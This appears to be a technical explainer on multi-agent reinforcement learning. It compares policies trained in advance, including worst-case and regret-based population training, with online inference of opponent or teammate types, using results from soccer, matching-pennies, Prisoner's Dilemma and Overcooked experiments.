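An agent that infers its opponent's type spends part of the game finding out whom it is playing. A designer can avoid this delay by training one policy beforehand and using it with everyone, but the policy's performance then depends on which players it trained with.

### Four policies to train in advance

| What the designer trains | What it assumes about the player met later | How it can fail |
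|---|---|---|
| A best response to one opponent | It is that opponent | It may lose to anyone who requires a different reply |
| An equilibrium strategy, through self-play | In a two-player zero-sum game, nothing; in other games, that the player follows the same equilibrium | It wins little from weak opponents and may clash with unfamiliar teammates |
| One policy for a whole population | The player comes from that population, with the same frequencies | It may do badly with rare or difficult members |
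| One policy for the worst-case mixture of a population | The player resembles some member | It may give up reward with easy partners |

Training against a fixed opponent doesn't always find the best response to it. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, estimates the best possible score with most of its test teammates by training a separate agent with each one. Agents trained with varied populations sometimes beat this estimate, even though they had never met the test teammate. The paper suggests that some teammates are hard to learn to play with when training only with them, and that skills learned with others carry over.

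In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. In two-player zero-sum games, suitable forms of self-play approach an equilibrium strategy. In Ganzfried's Kuhn poker test, such a strategy earned less than a third of what a best response earned. In a team game, the copies develop habits that suit each other, but an unfamiliar teammate may have developed different ones.

The result of training a policy against a population depends on how often each agent appears as well as which agents are included. A policy can score well on average and still fail completely with one partner in ten.

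### Two opponents and the cost of a compromise

*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) measures these trade-offs in a soccer game on a six-by-nine grid. A player scores by carrying the ball into the other's goal, and the game is a draw if nobody scores within 100 steps. The opponent either puts attack first (offensive mode) or only guards its goal (defensive mode). Both players' positions are visible. The table shows average rewards, with both modes assumed equally likely in the last column.

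| How the agent trained | Against offensive mode | Against defensive mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only against offensive mode | 0.897 | 0.480 | 0.69 |
| Only against defensive mode | −0.272 | 0.504 | 0.12 |
| Against both, without an opponent model | 0.811 | 0.498 | 0.65 |
| Against both, with an opponent model | 0.875 | 0.493 | 0.68 |

The agent that trained only against the defensive mode loses to the offensive mode on average. The agent that trained against both modes without an opponent model does slightly worse against each mode than the agent that trained only against that mode. Adding an opponent model, a second network whose input includes how often the opponent has made each kind of move, recovers about three quarters of that shortfall against the offensive mode.

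However, the agent that trained only against the offensive mode has an equally good average without inference. An agent that always knew the mode and used the right specialist would average 0.70, so inference could add only about 0.01 to the best single policy's average. A designer can calculate this limit before building an opponent model by averaging the best entries from each column and subtracting the highest row average.

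These whole-game averages don't show the delay before the agent recognises its opponent. The delay is easy to calculate in matching pennies. Suppose again that the opponent is equally likely to be a type that picks heads 80 percent of the time or a type that picks tails 80 percent of the time. An agent that infers the type picks the side that has come up more often and guesses when the counts are equal. The table shows expected winnings over ten rounds.

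| Agent | Opponent prefers heads | Opponent prefers tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks heads | +6 | −6 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Infers the type | +4.4 | +4.4 |
| Knows the type | +6 | +6 |

Here, tossing a coin earns none of the possible gain. The inferring agent's expected winnings are zero in the first round, 0.36 units in the second and 0.58 in the tenth, compared with 0.6 per round for an agent that knows the opponent's type. As the match gets longer, the inferring agent's total shortfall approaches 1.67 units. The shortfall is less than 3 percent of the possible winnings over 100 rounds, but 70 percent over two rounds. Inference takes longer when the opponent's choices are partly hidden.

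### Training for the worst mixture of partners

A designer who doesn't know how common each type will be can choose the policy that does best under the least favourable frequencies. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, look for the policy π that solves

max over π of [ min over β of Σ_θ β(θ) · U(π, θ) ]

where β is a probability distribution over the training partners and U(π, θ) is the policy's expected score with partner θ. The partners also include copies of the policy itself. The algorithm repeatedly improves the policy on the current mixture and then shifts the mixture towards the partners with which the policy scores worst. An exact solution has the highest possible worst-case score over the training partners, and no other mixture of them can push its average below that score.

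This method can waste training on partners with whom every policy scores badly. A second version therefore minimises the largest regret, the gap between the policy's score and the best possible score with the same partner. A partner who makes success impossible causes no regret, so the algorithm gives it no weight. But this version requires a best response to every partner, and each took ten million steps to estimate in the cooking experiment below. For ten partners, that is 100 million steps, compared with at most 40 million to train the policy itself.

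A three-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the two versions differ. Mutual cooperation pays each player 4 per round and mutual defection pays 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. One of the nine training partners always defects, so no policy can earn more than 3 with it over the three rounds. The version that maximises the worst-case score earns this 3, compared with 2 for a policy trained on a uniform mixture, but it trains almost entirely against the defector and never learns how to respond to cooperation. Its largest regret is 9, the same as for two copies of a policy that always defects, which earn 3 each when they could have earned 12. The regret version lowers the largest regret to 3.79, but its worst score is 2.26.

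Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new partners. If every new partner's action probabilities are within a distance ε of some training partner's, the worst-case score falls by at most

ε · T² · r / 2

where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward for one step. In their Prisoner's Dilemma test, with ε = 0.5, this allows a fall of 11.25 from a score of 3. Scores can't be negative, so the guarantee is empty even in this tiny game. In practice, the worst-case score with 512 new partners was still 3.

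The cooking experiment is closer to games where hidden information matters. Two players make tomato soup, each sees only part of the kitchen, and each delivery earns both players 20 points. Every method trained for up to 40 million steps. Methods that used a population had the same ten training partners, which differed in how much they valued the other player's reward and how strongly they avoided penalties. The researchers then tested the policies with ten new partners generated the same way. In fictitious play, the agent trains with earlier versions of itself.

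| Training method | Average score | Score with the worst partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the worst-case score | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Minimise the largest regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Uniform mixture of partners | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Fictitious play | 152.2 | 16.7 | 369.7 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

The two worst-case methods roughly doubled the uniform mixture's score with the worst partner. They also had higher averages. Even with the training partners, the first method averaged 266.9 and the uniform mixture 209.7. This is surprising because uniform training aims for a high average over those partners, so the uniform policy must have been far from the best possible one when training stopped. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mixture works like a curriculum that makes learning easier. If so, part of the advantage comes from faster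 training and might shrink with a larger training budget. The results also come from only three training runs per method.

### Where the two approaches meet

All the cooking policies in that experiment are recurrent networks, so they can respond to what a partner has done. For networks like these, offline training has the same goal as online inference. A network with memory that trains on types drawn from some distribution ideally learns the Bayes-optimal policy for that distribution, which is also the policy a planner seeks when it uses that distribution as its prior. In matching pennies, both should arrive at the rule of following the more frequent side. The network has to learn what to do after every history that might come up, while the planner only has to compute what to do after the history that has occurred.

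Using Villin and colleagues' worst-case mixture as the planner's prior would not carry over their guarantee. They point out that a best response to that mixture is guaranteed to be optimal only for the mixture itself. In a single round of the matching pennies example, the worst-case mixture is half and half. Always picking heads is a best response to it but loses 0.6 on average to an opponent who prefers tails.

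Online methods also rely on offline training. For the two-predator hunt, training the five networks used by POTMMCP, Schwartz and colleagues' tree-search planner, took about 50 million steps in total. Petran and Edelkamp's opponent model predicts where an opponent in a food-gathering game is heading, and it needs training before the rest of the agent. When the model and the network that chooses moves started from scratch together, the early predictions were useless, and the network learned to ignore them and rarely recovered.

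### Computation, models and new types

| | Trained policy with memory | POTMMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Main computation for adapting | Before play | At every move |
| Model of the game | Not needed if the agent can practise | A simulator, including what the other player sees |
| New type | More training on the larger set | The type's policy and new payoff entries |
| New prior | Usually more training | New starting probabilities |
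| Signs of an error | Low scores | Low scores, and beliefs that the designer can inspect |

A policy that will play thousands of games clearly takes less computing time per game than a slow online planner, even counting its training. With 20 seconds per move, POTMMCP takes nearly 17 minutes for a 50-step hunt. In a small foraging game, *JaxAHT* trained LIAM, a recurrent agent that learns to model its teammates, for three million steps in 8 minutes and 22 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 30 million steps in its main benchmark would take about 84 minutes, roughly as long as five POTMMCP hunts. The games and computers differ, so this comparison gives only the order of magnitude.

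The calculation leaves out the search for good training settings. The *JaxAHT* researchers tried up to 140 configurations of each method on each task. For agents like LIAM, each trial on the easier tasks took seven million steps, so the search could take up to 980 million steps, over 30 times the length of one final training run. Schwartz and colleagues took their planner's main constants from earlier work and found that changing one of the others made little difference.

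Adding a sixth type to the two-predator hunt adds 11 entries to POTMMCP's table of 25 payoffs. With 1,000 games per entry and at most 50 steps per game, this takes no more than 550,000 simulated steps, and the planner needs no new training. But someone still has to supply the new type, and each existing type took ten million steps to train. If none of the planner's own policies works well with the new type, the designer may also want to train another policy to guide the search.

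To handle a new type of agent, a single trained network has to train with it and keep training with the old types. RecBayes, by Ribeiro and colleagues, combines a classifier with a library of policies. It can keep its old policies when a new team is added, but it needs a new policy for that team and must retrain its classifier.

### How errors show

A planner can sometimes detect that its set of agent types is wrong, because its predictions repeatedly fail to match its observations. A trained network can behave badly without giving any such sign, as Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They tested two kinds of transformer meant to adapt to a teammate using the history in their input. One had learned to continue records of other agents improving through practice, and the other to predict an expert's action.

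The game was a version of Overcooked with a limited view, random starting positions and a recipe that changed after each delivery. The teammate kept the same policy over many episodes, so evidence about it could build up. Even so, both kinds of transformer often scored below agents that acted at random, and they did not clearly improve as the history grew. Changing the length of the history did not solve the problem, nor did giving them the teammate's actions. The transformers were trained with neural network teammates but tested with teammates that followed hand-written rules, so they had to respond to behaviour unlike anything in their training data.

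Schwartz and colleagues' tests with policies from outside the type set were milder, because the new policies came from the same training procedure as those in the set, with different random seeds. POTMMCP's score fell, but it still scored higher than the older planner, I-POMCP-PF. The two studies used different games and different degrees of novelty, so we can't conclude from them which approach works better with unfamiliar agents.

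### Comparisons at equal computation

Few studies directly compare the two approaches with equal computation, even among those from 2025 and 2026. The *JaxAHT* benchmark controls training budgets carefully, but none of its 11 algorithms searches over a belief about types during play. Schwartz and colleagues did not compare POTMMCP with a recurrent policy trained on the same mixture of types. That comparison would show which approach gets closer to the shared target for a given amount of computation.

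In *JaxAHT*, whether explicit teammate modelling helped a trained policy depended on the task and the modelling method. The paper compared a plain recurrent agent with two that model their teammates, LIAM and MeLIBA. MeLIBA also represents uncertainty about the teammate. All three had the same budget and training teammates. They did about equally well in two foraging tasks. In a small version of Hanabi, both modelling methods did markedly worse than the plain agent. In two Overcooked kitchens, MeLIBA did substantially better than the other two.

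The researchers attribute this to roles. In those kitchens, the agent should do different work with a partner who fetches onions than with one who delivers dishes. In the other tasks, a recurrent agent may learn all it needs from reward, as Mon-Williams and colleagues found it can, and the extra training task may interfere. This explanation is still a hypothesis because the benchmark didn't vary the role structure on its own.

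Petran and Edelkamp compare a learner that has an opponent model with an otherwise identical baseline, but the two were not equally prepared. The opponent model was first trained on recorded games between greedy and simple players, the two kinds of food-seeking opponents that the agent later faced in tests. The learner itself had never played against the simple opponent, but its opponent model had already learned from that opponent's games, an advantage the baseline lacked.

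### Which conditions favour each approach

Online planning works best when the designer has an accurate simulator, a short list of plausible types and several seconds per move. It also suits problems where the list or the prior changes often, or where the agent will play too few games to justify long training. A trained policy with memory is a better choice when moves must be fast, when the agent will play many games, or when the designer has no model but can arrange plenty of practice. Its practice partners must resemble the players it will meet.

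A single policy without inference can be enough if it does nearly as well as a policy that knows the other agent's type, as the offensive specialist does in the soccer game. It may also be the only realistic choice if the game ends before the agent can identify any types. Against a strong or deceptive opponent in a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy or a response that limits losses is safer. Worst-case training suits teamwork in which one very bad partnership matters more than average performance, as long as success is possible with the training partners.

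Sometimes an agent can't practise, for example because collisions with people would be dangerous. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) infer the teammates' types before play, using only records of earlier interactions. Their method uses part of the records to find the types that best explain the teammates' actions, and the rest to estimate how often each candidate policy would cause unwanted events such as collisions. It then returns the most rewarding candidate that meets the safety limits with a chosen level of confidence, or no policy if none does. The guarantee holds only if the teammates behave as they did in the records, whatever the agent does. If they might change or react to the new policy, the agent still has to adapt during play.
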